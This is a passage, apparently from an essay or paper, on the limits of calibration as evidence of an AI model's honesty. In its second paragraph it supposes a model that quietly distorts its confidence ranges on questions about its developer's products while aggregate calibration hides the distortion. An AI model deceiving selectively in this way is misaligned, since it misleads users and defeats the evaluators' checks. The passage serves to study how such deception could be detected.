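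This argument is less convincing when users can't check the answers or their questions differ from those in the test. RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 outside its training task, and a user with a new kind of question has no past results to use in correcting the numbers. An honest range at least conveys the model's own estimate of its uncertainty about that question, although that estimate may also be wrong.

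Calibration is also an average, so a model could be dishonest on a few subjects without changing it much. Suppose a model gives honest, calibrated 90% ranges on 980 questions. On another 20, about its developer's products, it distorts the ranges so that they contain the truth only 40% of the time. Overall coverage would be 89%, one point below 90%, and chance alone often moves a perfectly calibrated model's coverage that far on 1,000 questions. A suspicious evaluator could check the 20 questions separately, but even honest, calibrated ranges can have coverage anywhere between about 75% and 100% on so few questions. Comparing each stated range with a separate measure of the model's belief could reveal the distortion without waiting for the answers.
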